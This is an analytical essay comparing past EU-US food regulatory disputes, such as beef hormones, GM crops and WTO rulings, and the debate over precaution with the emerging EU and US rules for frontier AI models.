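# What earlier transatlantic regulatory clashes predict about cooperation on frontier AI safety

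## The two regulatory systems, the trade rules between them, and the new rules for frontier AI

Since the 1980s the European Union and the United States have fought trade disputes over food. The EU banned beef from cattle raised on growth hormones, delayed approvals of genetically modified crops and barred poultry that American processors rinse in chemicals. American officials considered these measures trade barriers without a scientific basis. They challenged all three at the World Trade Organization (WTO), which administers the main treaties on trade, and also put tariffs on European goods over the beef ban. During the same decades the two sides came to accept each other's inspections of medicine factories and certification of aircraft, with little notice outside those industries.

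A similar disagreement may be forming over artificial intelligence. American companies make most frontier AI models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Since August 2026 the EU has had legal powers to inspect those models and order them off its market, while the United States still has no comparable federal statute. On the surface this resembles the beef dispute, with an exporter that has light rules, an importer that has heavier ones, and a product whose dangers experts dispute. Whether the resemblance goes deeper depends on which part of the old disputes one compares. Those disputes involved several separate questions, including how early a regulator may act on an uncertain harm, what counts as a proper risk assessment, and when one government can rely on another's tests. The analogy may therefore fail for tariffs but still hold for inspections. The food cases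 are useful as evidence because most are old enough to have outcomes.

### Who decides about food

The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts food law, and the European Parliament and the national ministers in the Council adopt it. The Commission obtains a scientific opinion before many individual decisions under that law, such as whether to allow imports of a particular genetically modified maize. Since 2002 that opinion has usually come from the European Food Safety Authority, which the EU created after the mad cow disease crisis of the 1990s badly damaged public trust in official advice.

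The Authority handles risk assessment, which means estimating how likely and how severe a harm is. The Commission and the member states handle risk management, which means deciding what to do about the risk. Member states' representatives vote on the Commission's draft decision, and approval takes a qualified majority of 55% of the states, representing 65% of the EU's population. If there is no qualified majority for or against the draft, the decision returns to the Commission. A product can therefore receive a favourable scientific opinion and still wait years while governments argue.

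American law assigns regulatory decisions to federal agencies by type of product. The Food and Drug Administration covers most foods and livestock drugs, including growth hormones. The Department of Agriculture inspects meat and poultry. It also protects crops against pests, which is how it came to oversee field trials of genetically modified plants. The Environmental Protection Agency regulates pesticides, including any that an engineered plant makes in its own tissue. In 1986 the White House published a framework that divided biotechnology among the three agencies under existing laws, and Congress never wrote a separate safety statute for modified crops. Each agency both assesses a risk and decides what to do about it. State governments don't vote on the decision, but opponents can sue.

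These arrangements explain some of the bad temper in the disputes. A European refusal that follows a favourable scientific opinion looks to American officials like politics presented as safety. European officials answer that a society's level of protection, meaning how much risk its people should bear, is a political question for elected governments to settle.

### What the WTO can do about a ban

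Two WTO agreements, both in force since 1995, limit the restrictions either side may place on the other's exports. The SPS Agreement ("sanitary and phytosanitary") covers measures on food safety and on animal and plant health, and requires governments to base them on science. The TBT Agreement ("technical barriers to trade") covers other technical regulations and standards for goods. Both let each government choose its own level of protection. Disputes are about whether a particular measure has the justification the treaty requires.

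A government that thinks another has broken these rules starts by requesting consultations, and the two have 60 days to settle. If they fail, the complainant can ask the Dispute Settlement Body, in which every WTO member sits, to set up a panel, normally of three trade specialists. The accused government can block the request once, but at the next meeting the panel goes ahead unless every member present, including the complainant, agrees to drop it.

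The panel takes written submissions, holds hearings, consults scientists if it wants to, and writes a report. The rules give it six months, or nine at the outside; the case on genetically modified crops took about three years. Either side may then appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body, a standing court of seven members. The Dispute Settlement Body adopts the result unless all members oppose it, so the loser has no veto. (Under the GATT, the treaty system that came before the WTO, the loser did have one.)

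A government that has lost must bring its measure into line within a "reasonable period", usually no more than 15 months. If the two sides disagree about whether it has done so, a further panel can rule on that. A government that still does not comply can offer compensation, usually lower tariffs on other goods. If the two sides cannot agree on compensation, the complainant asks for permission to suspend concessions, which means raising its own tariffs on the loser's exports. Arbitrators settle any dispute about the amount, which may not exceed the trade the complainant is losing.

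The WTO has no remedy beyond authorizing these tariffs. It cannot strike down a national law or award damages for past losses, so a government that cares enough about a measure can keep it and accept the tariffs, as the EU did in the beef hormones dispute.

Even this much has not worked reliably since December 2019. The United States blocked new appointments to the Appellate Body until too few members remained to hear a case. A government that loses before a panel can now appeal to a body that cannot hear the appeal, which leaves the panel's report without legal effect. The EU and a group of other members agreed in 2020 to use arbitration among themselves instead, but the United States has not joined. A transatlantic case about AI would probably end without a binding ruling unless both governments wanted one. The two agreements might not apply anyway, since they cover goods and most customers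 use frontier models over the internet, as a service. Under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, the US executive can also investigate a foreign practice and respond with tariffs without going to a panel.

The main disputes and agreements, in order of date:

| Date | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
| From 1989 | EU ban on imports of hormone-treated beef | The EU lost at the WTO in 1998 and faced authorised tariffs from 1999. It kept the ban and opened a quota for hormone-free beef in 2009. |
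| From 1997 | EU ban on poultry washed in chemicals | The United States complained to the WTO in 2009, but no panellists ever took their seats. The ban stands. |
| 1998 | Mutual Recognition Agreement on tests and inspections in six sectors | Some sectors worked and others stalled. Recognition of medicine inspections began only in 2017. |
| 1998–2004 | Halt in EU approvals of genetically modified crops | The EU resumed approvals in May 2004. A WTO panel ruled against it in 2006. |
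| 1999 | Veterinary agreement on equivalent hygiene and animal health rules | Partial use |
| 2008 | Aviation safety agreement | In force since 2011 |
| 2013–2016 | Talks on a Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership | The talks stopped without a treaty. |
| 2021–2024 | Trade and Technology Council, a standing forum of ministers | Last ministerial meeting in April 2024 |
| 2025 | Joint statement on a trade framework | It set a 15% ceiling on US tariffs for most EU goods. |

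### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The EU's 2024 AI Act includes rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build products on. These rules have applied since 2 August 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk and runs a guide to the Act, every provider must keep technical documentation up to date, give information to the companies that build on its model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. A provider that releases its model under a free and open-source licence needs only the copyright policy and the summary, unless the model presents a systemic risk.

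"General-purpose AI model with systemic risk" is the Act's category for the most capable models. Frontier models fall into it chiefly because the Act presumes that a model belongs there once its training has used more than a set amount of computation. The provider then has two weeks to notify the Commission. The concern is large-scale harm, and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, models that escape human control, damage to fundamental rights, and incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material.

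Providers of these models must also evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, record and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure against theft and attack. Under SpringLex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024), a reprint of the Act, evaluation must follow "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" and include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do harm. This wording is broad, and because the state of the art shifts every few months, it gives companies rather little day-to-day guidance.

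The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice supplies the detail, and providers may rely on it to demonstrate compliance until the EU has a harmonised standard. Signing does not create a legal presumption of compliance, but the Commission has promised to concentrate on whether signatories keep to the Code. Most of the relevant providers have signed, according to the European Commission's explanatory note for companies, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

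The Act covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, regardless of nationality, and a provider from outside the Union must usually appoint a representative inside it. The Future of Life Institute thinks the rules might also cover a developer that sells its model only outside Europe, if another company builds that model into a product and sells the product in the EU. Nobody has yet tested this reading in practice.

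Providers had a year before anyone could enforce these duties against them, and models already on the market by August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to act through its AI Office, which has sole authority over the Act's rules on general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Member states vote on whether to approve a modified maize, but to evaluate an AI model the Office only has to consult the AI Board, where the member states sit. Developers can also release a frontier model without prior approval, unlike a modified crop, and the Commission steps in afterwards if it sees cause.

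It has three powers for that purpose, besides fines. Under Article 91 it can demand documents and information. Under Article 92 it can evaluate the model itself, either because the documents did not settle whether the provider complies or to investigate a systemic risk. The Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, can prompt such an investigation by sending the Office an alert, and the Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers. The European Commission's *Article 92*, an annotated official text, provides for access through an API (the interface other software uses to send queries to a model) and by further technical means, including source code. The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the work. It adopted an implementing regulation with the detailed procedure on 20 July, according to the law firm Sorainen (2026).

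The European Commission's *Article 93* contains the power that matters most for trade. The Commission may ask a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk, or to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". It can ask a provider to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at Union level. The clause on withdrawal has no such condition, only the general requirement that the request be "necessary and appropriate". This leaves room for an argument like the one in the hormone case, where the quality of the EU's scientific evidence decided the outcome. A structured dialogue with the provider may come first, and the Commission can make any commitments the provider offers in it legally binding.

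A provider can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, for breaching the Act's duties, refusing access to the model or ignoring a measure under Article 93. Refusing a request for information is also enough by itself to incur a fine (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The Commission has begun gently. Its note to companies calls informal compliance dialogues the "first tool of choice" and the formal powers a fallback. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about recent safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Uuk also describes an open letter in which civil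 society groups and researchers urged EU leaders to go further, with evaluations, fines and removal from the market. They pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations about themselves.

Staff may be the tighter limit. The Office's evaluation unit had 36 people in July, as Stan (2026) noted in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. The EU has postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, but the delay does not affect the powers over general-purpose models.

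### The American rules: voluntary tests, state laws, unfinished bills

The US government tests frontier models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body, under voluntary agreements with developers. The binding safety duties come from the states.

California's SB 53, the first of these state laws, has been in force since January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish the framework they use to assess and limit catastrophic risks, and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and which takes effect in January 2027, cuts the reporting time to 72 hours. Illinois went further than both when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026 (WGLT, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation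 bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). It requires developers to have independent outsiders audit their safety practices every year (Edinger, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, 2026). It is the first American law to do so. The Illinois law still stops short of what the AI Office can do under Article 92, because an audit of practices is not quite a test of the model.

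The three laws roughly share a template. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) describes the Illinois act as modelled on the other two and as part of a push by states to build a national framework without federal rules. *How Wide is the Atlantic?* (Gundani-Charumbira, 2026) summarises a conference at which Joseph Dunne, a public policy researcher at George Washington University, argued that both sides of the Atlantic started from the same concerns about trustworthy and safe systems, and that individual US states now legislate much as Europe does. This seems right for the three frontier laws, whose central duties (publishing a plan for managing risk and promptly reporting incidents) closely resemble duties in the AI Act and its Code.

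How long the state laws will last is less certain. President Trump has issued an executive order that aims to displace state AI laws and to cut funding to states that resist. An order of this kind cannot repeal a state statute, so the real threat to them lies in the courts and in Congress, where several proposals would replace state rules with federal ones:

- In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that would override state laws for three years. One safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).
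- On 23 July Obernolte and the Republican Scott Franklin, with Trahan among the cosponsors, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). As described in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would set uniform national standards for independent audits, incident reporting and assessments of catastrophic risk, with heavier duties for larger developers.
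- By September Senate negotiators were drafting a stronger bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that it would create a duty of care, so that developers would have to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block the release of models it judges unsafe, subject to challenge in federal court, and would override state laws.

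The Senate talks involve the majority leader, John Thune; the Commerce Committee's chairman, Ted Cruz; and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. By mid-September the senators had published no text and were still arguing over who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted to require developers to work with government experts.

Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December 2026. Any that do not pass before the new Congress convenes in January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in a legislature where, after the November elections, Democrats control both chambers. Until a federal bill passes, the division of labour on AI is close to the reverse of the one on food, where a single American agency could give an answer while European governments disagreed among themselves. In the EU, the Commission alone holds the legal powers over frontier models. In the United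 States, only California and Illinois can compel a developer to do anything, and neither state can sign a trade agreement with the EU.

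## Is Europe more precautionary than the United States?

Researchers who have compared what Europe and the United States actually regulate disagree about whether Europe is more precautionary. A common explanation of the food disputes is that Europeans regulate a possible danger early, while Americans wait for proof that it is real. Many people who expect a clash over AI reason from the same contrast. EU law seems to confirm it, because it contains the precautionary principle, the view that regulators may act against a possible serious harm before science has established it. But some versions of the principle require far more of a government than others.

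### Weak and strong precaution

Under the weak version of the precautionary principle, a government may not put off acting merely because the evidence is incomplete, but it still needs some grounds for concern and may take cost into account. The Rio Declaration of 1992, a UN statement of environmental principles that the United States also accepted, contains a weak version. The strong version puts the burden of proof on the seller, who must show that a product is acceptably safe before the government allows it on the market. Both sides of the Atlantic apply the strong version to new medicines, though few people think of drug licensing as precaution.

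American officials usually contrast precaution with "science-based" regulation, in which an agency identifies a harm, estimates its size, and then restricts the product only as far as the estimate justifies. *The Politics of Precaution* (The Regulatory Review, 2012), by David Vogel, a political scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, describes the contrast in terms of two kinds of mistake: false positives, which restrict something harmless, and false negatives, which let something harmful through. In Vogel's account, American procedures came to concentrate on avoiding false positives, while Europeans turned to precaution to reduce false negatives.

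Written law doesn't show a clear divide between a precautionary Europe and a less precautionary United States. The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 made precaution a basis of EU environmental policy, but the same article calls for an analysis of costs and benefits. American law has had strongly precautionary provisions for decades. The Delaney clause of 1958 banned any food additive that caused cancer in laboratory animals, however small the risk to people, and the Clean Air Act of 1970 required regulators to include "an adequate margin of safety".

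Both sides also separate risk assessment from risk management, though American agencies do both. In 1983 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, urged the agencies to keep the steps distinct, and they have broadly done so. Scientists on both sides mostly read the same studies, so the larger differences tend to arise over what to do about a risk. In the 1970s, for instance, the US Environmental Protection Agency banned the pesticides aldrin and dieldrin, while British regulators looked at the same evidence and permitted them.

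Trans fats, which raise the risk of heart disease, are a later example. The European Food Safety Authority reported on the danger in 2004. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required food labels to list trans fats by 2006, and in 2015 it gave companies three years to remove the main artificial source of these fats. Denmark had acted in 2003, but the Commission had still adopted no EU-wide limit by the end of 2016, according to the International Risk Governance Council's *Transatlantic patterns of risk regulation* (2017). An EU limit followed in 2019. Beef hormones are a partial exception, because the two sides also disputed the risk assessment itself, and WTO judges held that precaution did not excuse the EU from having such an assessment.

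### Vogel's reversal

Vogel argues that Europe replaced the United States as the generally stricter regulator around 1990. For the previous three decades, American rules were usually stricter on pesticides, car emissions, ozone-depleting chemicals and new medicines. After Congress tightened drug law in 1962, the FDA typically approved new drugs years after German and British regulators had. Since 1990, the EU has more often been stricter, including on hormones for beef and dairy cattle, antibiotics in animal feed, genetically modified crops and industrial chemicals.

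Trade complaints fit this pattern. Europeans brought cases against older American measures, including fuel economy rules for cars, a ban on some tuna imports and a chemicals tax that funded toxic waste cleanup. Americans have usually brought the complaints over rules written since the mid-1980s.

Vogel gives three causes. Public alarm about risks became louder and more frequent in Europe than in the United States. Until 1990, American politicians of both parties had often supported environmental rules, but they then split over them, while European leaders on the right and left kept backing strict standards. And American agencies had to justify new rules with increasingly demanding risk assessments.

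Mad cow disease, a fatal brain disease of cattle, did much to produce the alarm in Europe. It spread in Britain through feed that contained the remains of infected animals. For years the British government told people that beef was safe, and the European Commission accepted its assurances. On 20 March 1996 the government reported a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease in humans, that was probably caused by eating infected beef. The Commission banned British beef exports a week later. By May 2015 doctors had diagnosed the new form in 228 people worldwide, 177 of them in the United Kingdom, according to IRGC.

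Genetically modified food was reaching European shops at the time, and the share of British people strongly opposed to it rose from 29% in 1996 to 40% in 1998. Official scientists had wrongly assured the public that beef was safe, so people gave less weight to their reassurances about modified soya. The single market made this worse because a shopper in Lyon now also depended on food inspectors in fourteen other countries. On this account, Europeans were wary because they had stopped trusting the people who vouched for the technology, not because they especially disliked technology. Trust could be lost in the same way elsewhere, or recover in Europe.

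Vogel's explanation is weaker on American procedure. *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants* (Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues, 2013) points out that presidents Carter and Reagan ordered economic reviews of new regulations at least a decade before the supposed turning point. The EU adopted similar reviews from 2001. If such reviews restrain precaution, their timing doesn't fit his explanation for either the US or the EU.

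### Where the Americans were stricter

Mad cow disease also fits Vogel's argument poorly, because the United States reacted more strictly than Europe on several points. It banned British cattle and some cattle products in 1989, and it banned beef from the whole EU from 1997 until 2014.

American rules on blood went further still. In 1999 the FDA told blood banks to turn away anyone who had spent more than six months in the United Kingdom during the outbreak. Nobody then knew whether the human disease could pass through a transfusion, and the agency called this a theoretical possibility. In 2002 it cut the limit to three months and accepted that the policy might exclude about 5% of donors. The EU set no common restriction, though France, Germany and several other countries made their own. The EU was stricter on testing cattle. From 2001 it required a test on every slaughtered animal over thirty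 months old, while the United States tested animals that looked ill.

IRGC also gives examples of stricter American food rules. Pasteurisation rules meant to keep out listeria and other bacteria excluded some young raw-milk cheeses commonly eaten in Europe, such as traditional French reblochon. A 1938 law against embedding objects in food kept out chocolate eggs with a toy inside, which were sold in European supermarkets. American limits on pesticide residues were also generally tighter.

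Vogel left the blood rules out of his book because he was studying risks caused by business. Wiener and colleagues objected that blood banks and hospitals are businesses, as are the farms and feed companies that spread the disease. Vogel's focus on business risks is easier to defend in a study of consumer and environmental law than in a general account of how Americans and Europeans feel about risk, which is how people often use the book.

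### Scoring a hundred risks

Anyone can add examples to either list, so Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues tried to choose their cases at random in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States* (2005). They collected 403 lists of risks, mostly from academic studies of how people perceive danger, and merged the duplicates to get 2,878 distinct risks to health, safety or the environment. They then drew 100 of these.

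Two of the researchers scored each risk for every year from 1970 to 2004. They assigned +1 if European rules were stricter, −1 if American rules were, and 0 if the rules were equally strict or they could not tell. They worked independently, then compared results and agreed on a joint score. In a second version, they gave less weight to judgments they were unsure about.

Across all risks and years, the average was −0.02 unweighted and 0.04 weighted, and neither figure differs significantly from zero. Europe became somewhat stricter relative to the United States after 1990, but between the first five years and the last five the average moved by only 0.12 unweighted and 0.06 weighted. Those shifts are equivalent to six and three risks in a hundred, respectively, switching from stricter in America to stricter in Europe. Europe was not clearly stricter on the nine food and farming risks in the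 sample either.

The individual risks followed quite different paths:

| Pattern, 1970–2004 | Number of risks |
|---|---|
| Equally strict throughout | 33 |
| Europe stricter throughout | 11 |
| United States stricter throughout | 9 |
| Shift towards greater European strictness | 21 |
| Shift towards greater American strictness | 14 |
| Back and forth, or some other pattern | 12 |

Only five of the 21 cases that shifted towards Europe were full reversals of the kind Vogel describes, in which the United States was stricter at first and Europe was stricter by the end.

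The scoring has weaknesses, most of which the researchers list themselves. They compared rules on paper without checking enforcement, and recorded which side was stricter but not by how much. They found no information for 12 of the 100 risks and scored them as ties, which pushes the result towards "no difference", although ties remain the most common pattern without them. Older European rules were hard to find from an American university, so the early American lead in the plain scores may partly reflect rules they missed. The two scorers differed by about 0.1 on average, roughly as much as the whole shift they were trying to detect, although both saw the same slight movement towards Europe after 1990. The data stop in 2004, before the EU's main chemicals law and well before anyone was regulating AI models.

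The most serious objection is that the study counts every risk equally. Vogel suspected that the important risks had shifted further towards greater European precaution than the rest. Wiener and colleagues replied that tobacco and fine-particle air pollution, which do enormous harm, had both shifted the other way. They also made a preliminary attempt to isolate the risks caused by business, which left 80 of the hundred, including the same five reversals.

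That answers Vogel on health but less fully on politics, because a risk that harms few people can still matter a great deal to voters and trade ministers. Both camps find that Europe has been stricter since 1990 on beef hormones, genetically modified food, chemicals and climate change. They disagree about whether those cases reflect a broader pattern, and on that question the random sample is the better evidence.

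Wiener and Rogers (2002), in *Comparing Precaution in the United States and Europe*, considered five explanations for transatlantic differences in precaution: sensible tailoring of rules to local conditions, political systems, perceptions of risk, trade protection and legal systems. None fitted the whole pattern, and they concluded that the circumstances of each risk matter more than national style. *The Reality of Precaution* (Fabry and Garbasso, 2014), a summary of a later book by Wiener's group for a European think tank, likewise describes precaution on both sides as "occasional and selective".

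### What the famous disputes can predict

The transatlantic differences over beef and genetically modified crops are famous because they became disputes. A forecaster who studies only such cases will overestimate how often regulatory differences lead to conflict, because the sample leaves out differences that never caused a dispute.

*The transatlantic regulatory relationship* (Young 2023) counts four disputes over regulation between the EU and the United States in more than 27 years of the WTO. Two were about hormones and modified crops. The other two were an American complaint about chemically washed poultry and a European complaint about an American ban on poultry imports, and neither side pursued its case. Young also looked at milder objections. Between 1995 and 2007 the EU notified the WTO of 676 regulations, and the US Trade Representative named 28 of them, about 4%, as trade barriers.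 The EU objected to 33 of 2,275 American regulations, a little over 1%.

Most differences in regulation, then, cause no dispute between governments. The food disputes still show how a conflict develops once it has begun, including who gives way and how long it takes, but they can't show how likely a conflict over AI is.

Young's percentages can't settle that either. Many of the 676 notified rules are obscure technical standards, while the AI Act applies to some of America's most valuable companies. WTO figures also miss conflicts that never reach the WTO. *Beyond "US Innovates, Europe Regulates"*, the German Marshall Fund's account of a visit by American state legislators to Paris and Brussels in December 2025, mentions American tariff threats over the EU's laws on online platforms. So 4% is probably too low for a rule like the AI Act, though nobody has a good way to estimate by how much.

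### Does the contrast hold for AI?

Events in 2026 count against both the claim that Europe is precautionary and the claim that the United States is not. The simple forecast that the two will clash over AI depends on that contrast.

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026. They cover AI that helps decide who gets a job, a school place or a loan, and AI in policing and critical infrastructure, among other uses. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay. Parliament backed the final version by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The amending law took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline, and moved the start for these uses to December 2027. The preamble to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay to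 late technical standards, many national authorities not being ready, and higher-than-expected costs for companies.

The EU let the systems operate and postponed the rules, whereas a government committed to strong precaution would have kept the systems off the market until the standards were ready. The EU did not retreat on everything, though. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the Commission wanted the new start date to depend on its own later decision that standards were available, but the Council and Parliament both refused. They set fixed dates instead. They also banned, from December 2026, AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, after a scandal over Grok, the chatbot made by the American company xAI. The ban is close to the pattern Vogel described, in which a rule quickly follows public alarm.

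The delay also did not apply to the rules for general-purpose models. The EU has therefore postponed its protections against fairly familiar harms, such as biased hiring software, but kept to its timetable for the rules on large-scale dangers, for which the evidence is much less settled. Because precaution means acting before the evidence is settled, the rules it kept on schedule are the more precautionary ones. Even these are closer to the weak version of the precautionary principle than the strong one, since a developer can release a frontier model without anyone's approval.

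Meanwhile, the American government has become more cautious. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI evaluate their models before release, as OpenAI and Anthropic had done since 2024. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for a White House that had put fast innovation first. A June executive order asks developers to share models with the government up to 30 days before release and states that it does not create mandatory licensing, according to TechYes' *Trump ai executive order* (2026), a repost of a news report.

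Testing a model for dangerous abilities before anyone has used it to do damage is precautionary in the ordinary sense. American testing is voluntary, however. A developer that refuses CAISI breaks no federal law, whereas one that refuses the AI Office risks a fine. This difference is important, but it concerns legal force rather than precaution, and a change of president or an act of Congress could remove it. If the Senate's draft bill became law with its power to block unsafe models, American rules on release would be stricter than the EU's.

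The two governments may differ more over which harms to worry about than over how cautious to be. The United States has often been most cautious about threats that looked like an infection or an attack, as in its rules on blood donors and its response to terrorism. The CAISI tests fit that pattern. They concentrate on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The EU's Code of Practice also covers those dangers, along with harmful manipulation and the loss of human control over a model. The United States would probably put up little resistance to an EU order withdrawing a model because it helped people build weapons, but an order withdrawing one for manipulating its users could easily cause a trade fight.

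A difference in rules becomes a dispute only when exporters lose enough to get their government involved. American pasteurisation rules have kept French cheesemakers out of a large market for decades, but the EU has never challenged the rules at the WTO. American AI developers still sell their models in Europe, and most of the large developers have signed the EU's Code of Practice. They would have more reason to complain if the Commission ordered a model off the market, which it has the power to do but had not done by early December 2026.

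## Basing a ban on a risk assessment: the beef hormone rulings

A Commission order against an American model would start an argument about evidence. The longest such transatlantic argument was over growth hormones in beef. WTO judges ruled on it in 1998 and 2008, and had to decide how much a government must know about a danger before it can ban a product.

The dispute concerned six hormones that cattle farmers in the United States and Canada use to make animals put on weight faster. Oestradiol-17β, progesterone and testosterone occur naturally in animals and people, while trenbolone acetate, zeranol and melengestrol acetate (MGA) are synthetic. Studies had linked some of these hormones to cancer, so Europeans worried about the traces left in meat.

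### From the first ban to the WTO

According to the WTO Appellate Body's *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)* (1998), the EU's ministers first restricted hormones in 1981. They banned MGA for growth promotion but left the other five to each member state until scientists had studied them further. Four or five states allowed some of the hormones and the rest banned them, which distorted competition between beef farmers and hampered trade inside the common market. Scandals over smuggled and black-market veterinary drugs also alarmed consumers.

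In December 1985 the ministers also banned the other five for growth promotion. The European Court of Justice annulled that directive on procedural grounds in February 1988, and the ministers adopted essentially the same text less than two weeks later. The ban covered both European and imported meat. Vets could still use the natural hormones for medical treatment and breeding.

The SPS Agreement gave the ban's opponents a better legal argument from 1995, because it required governments to base food safety measures on science. The United States complained in January 1996, and Canada followed a few months later. The same three panellists heard both cases, and in August 1997 they ruled that the EU had broken the agreement in three ways. It had departed from international standards without justification, it had not based the ban on a risk assessment, and it had treated similar risks so inconsistently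 that the ban amounted to a disguised trade barrier. The EU appealed, and the United States and Canada appealed on smaller points.

### What counts as a risk assessment

The Codex Alimentarius Commission, a joint body of two UN agencies, publishes international food standards. Its standards covered five of the six hormones and allowed their use if farmers followed good veterinary practice. Article 3 of the SPS Agreement requires governments to base their measures on such standards where they exist. The panel took "based on" to mean "conform to", which would have turned Codex recommendations into binding law.

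The WTO Appellate Body reversed this. It held that Article 3.3 gives a government an autonomous right to choose a higher level of protection than the international standard implies, and that a complainant must make a plausible case against the measure before the government has to defend it. A measure stricter than the standard must still satisfy Article 5.1, which requires governments to base their measures on a risk assessment.

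Most of the case was about what Article 5.1 requires. The agreement defines a food risk assessment as an evaluation of the "potential for adverse effects" on health from additives, contaminants, toxins or disease-causing organisms in food, drink or animal feed. The panel had read "potential" as probability, but the appeal judges read it as possibility, so an assessment need not quantify the risk or show that it exceeds some minimum size. There must still be an ascertainable risk, beyond the theoretical doubt that always remains because science can never prove a substance perfectly safe.

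The Appellate Body also let governments use more kinds of evidence. The panel had limited risk assessment to laboratory science and left social and political considerations to risk management, a term that does not appear in the SPS Agreement. The Appellate Body held that an assessment may cover risks in "the real world where people live and work and die", including the risk that farmers misuse a drug and inspectors fail to catch them. A government may also rely on an assessment by another country or an international body. The science had to support the ban, but the EU did not have to prove, as the panel had required, that its officials considered the science when they adopted it.

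The WTO Appellate Body required a "rational relationship" between a measure and the risk assessment behind it, meaning that the results of the assessment must "sufficiently warrant" the measure. It said that governments usually follow mainstream scientific opinion but may act in good faith on a "divergent opinion coming from qualified and respected sources", especially where the danger threatens lives.

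By this point the EU had won most of the argument about the test, but it still failed it. Reports on five of the hormones by its own scientific committees in 1982, and by the Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives, which advises Codex, in 1988 and 1989, had concluded that they were safe as growth promoters if farmers used them properly. To argue otherwise, the EU relied mainly on 1987 reviews by the International Agency for Research on Cancer, the World Health Organization's cancer body, and on articles and opinions by individual scientists. These showed that the hormones could cause cancer in general, but none had examined the small residues in meat from treated cattle. The judges called such studies "relevant" but not "sufficiently specific to the case at hand".

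One of the panel's scientific advisers, Dr Lucier, had offered evidence closer to what the EU needed, estimating that the added hormones might cause cancer in between zero and one person in a million. The judges gave his estimate little weight because it did not come from research on residues in meat. A minority view could in principle support a ban, but this was a single opinion contradicted by studies of those residues.

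The argument about misuse failed for a similar reason. The EU said that farmers might implant hormones wrongly or exceed the dose, and the Appellate Body agreed that a risk assessment could consider this. It then looked for an assessment of that danger and found only a 1995 conference paper, which set out a framework for studying the problem but did not carry out the study.

There was almost no public evidence about MGA. The United States and Canada said the studies they knew of were confidential commercial property and declined to submit them. The judges upheld the finding that the EU had no risk assessment for MGA, so the EU lost on this hormone because it lacked evidence that existed on the exporters' side.

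### Consistency and precaution

Article 5.5 concerns governments that are strict about one risk and relaxed about a similar one. A complainant must show that the government set different levels of protection in comparable situations, that the difference was arbitrary or unjustifiable, and that it resulted in discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade.

The panel had compared the ban on added hormones with the EU's tolerance of hormones that occur naturally in foods such as eggs and broccoli. The WTO Appellate Body thought this comparison absurd, because a government could only remove the inconsistency by regulating ordinary food on an enormous scale. The comparison with carbadox was much harder for the EU to answer. The EU let farmers mix this antimicrobial drug into piglets' feed, where it also promoted growth, even though it was a known carcinogen that damages genes. The Appellate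 Body examined the EU's explanations and agreed with the panel that the difference in treatment was unjustifiable.

They nonetheless cleared the EU under Article 5.5, because they did not believe that the ban's purpose was to keep out American beef. The record showed real public anxiety about cancer and black-market drugs, and a real need to harmonise conflicting national laws. European farmers could not use the hormones either. Consumers' wish for drug-free meat was evidence of the EU's good faith under Article 5.5, but it did not count under Article 5.1, where only the risk assessment mattered.

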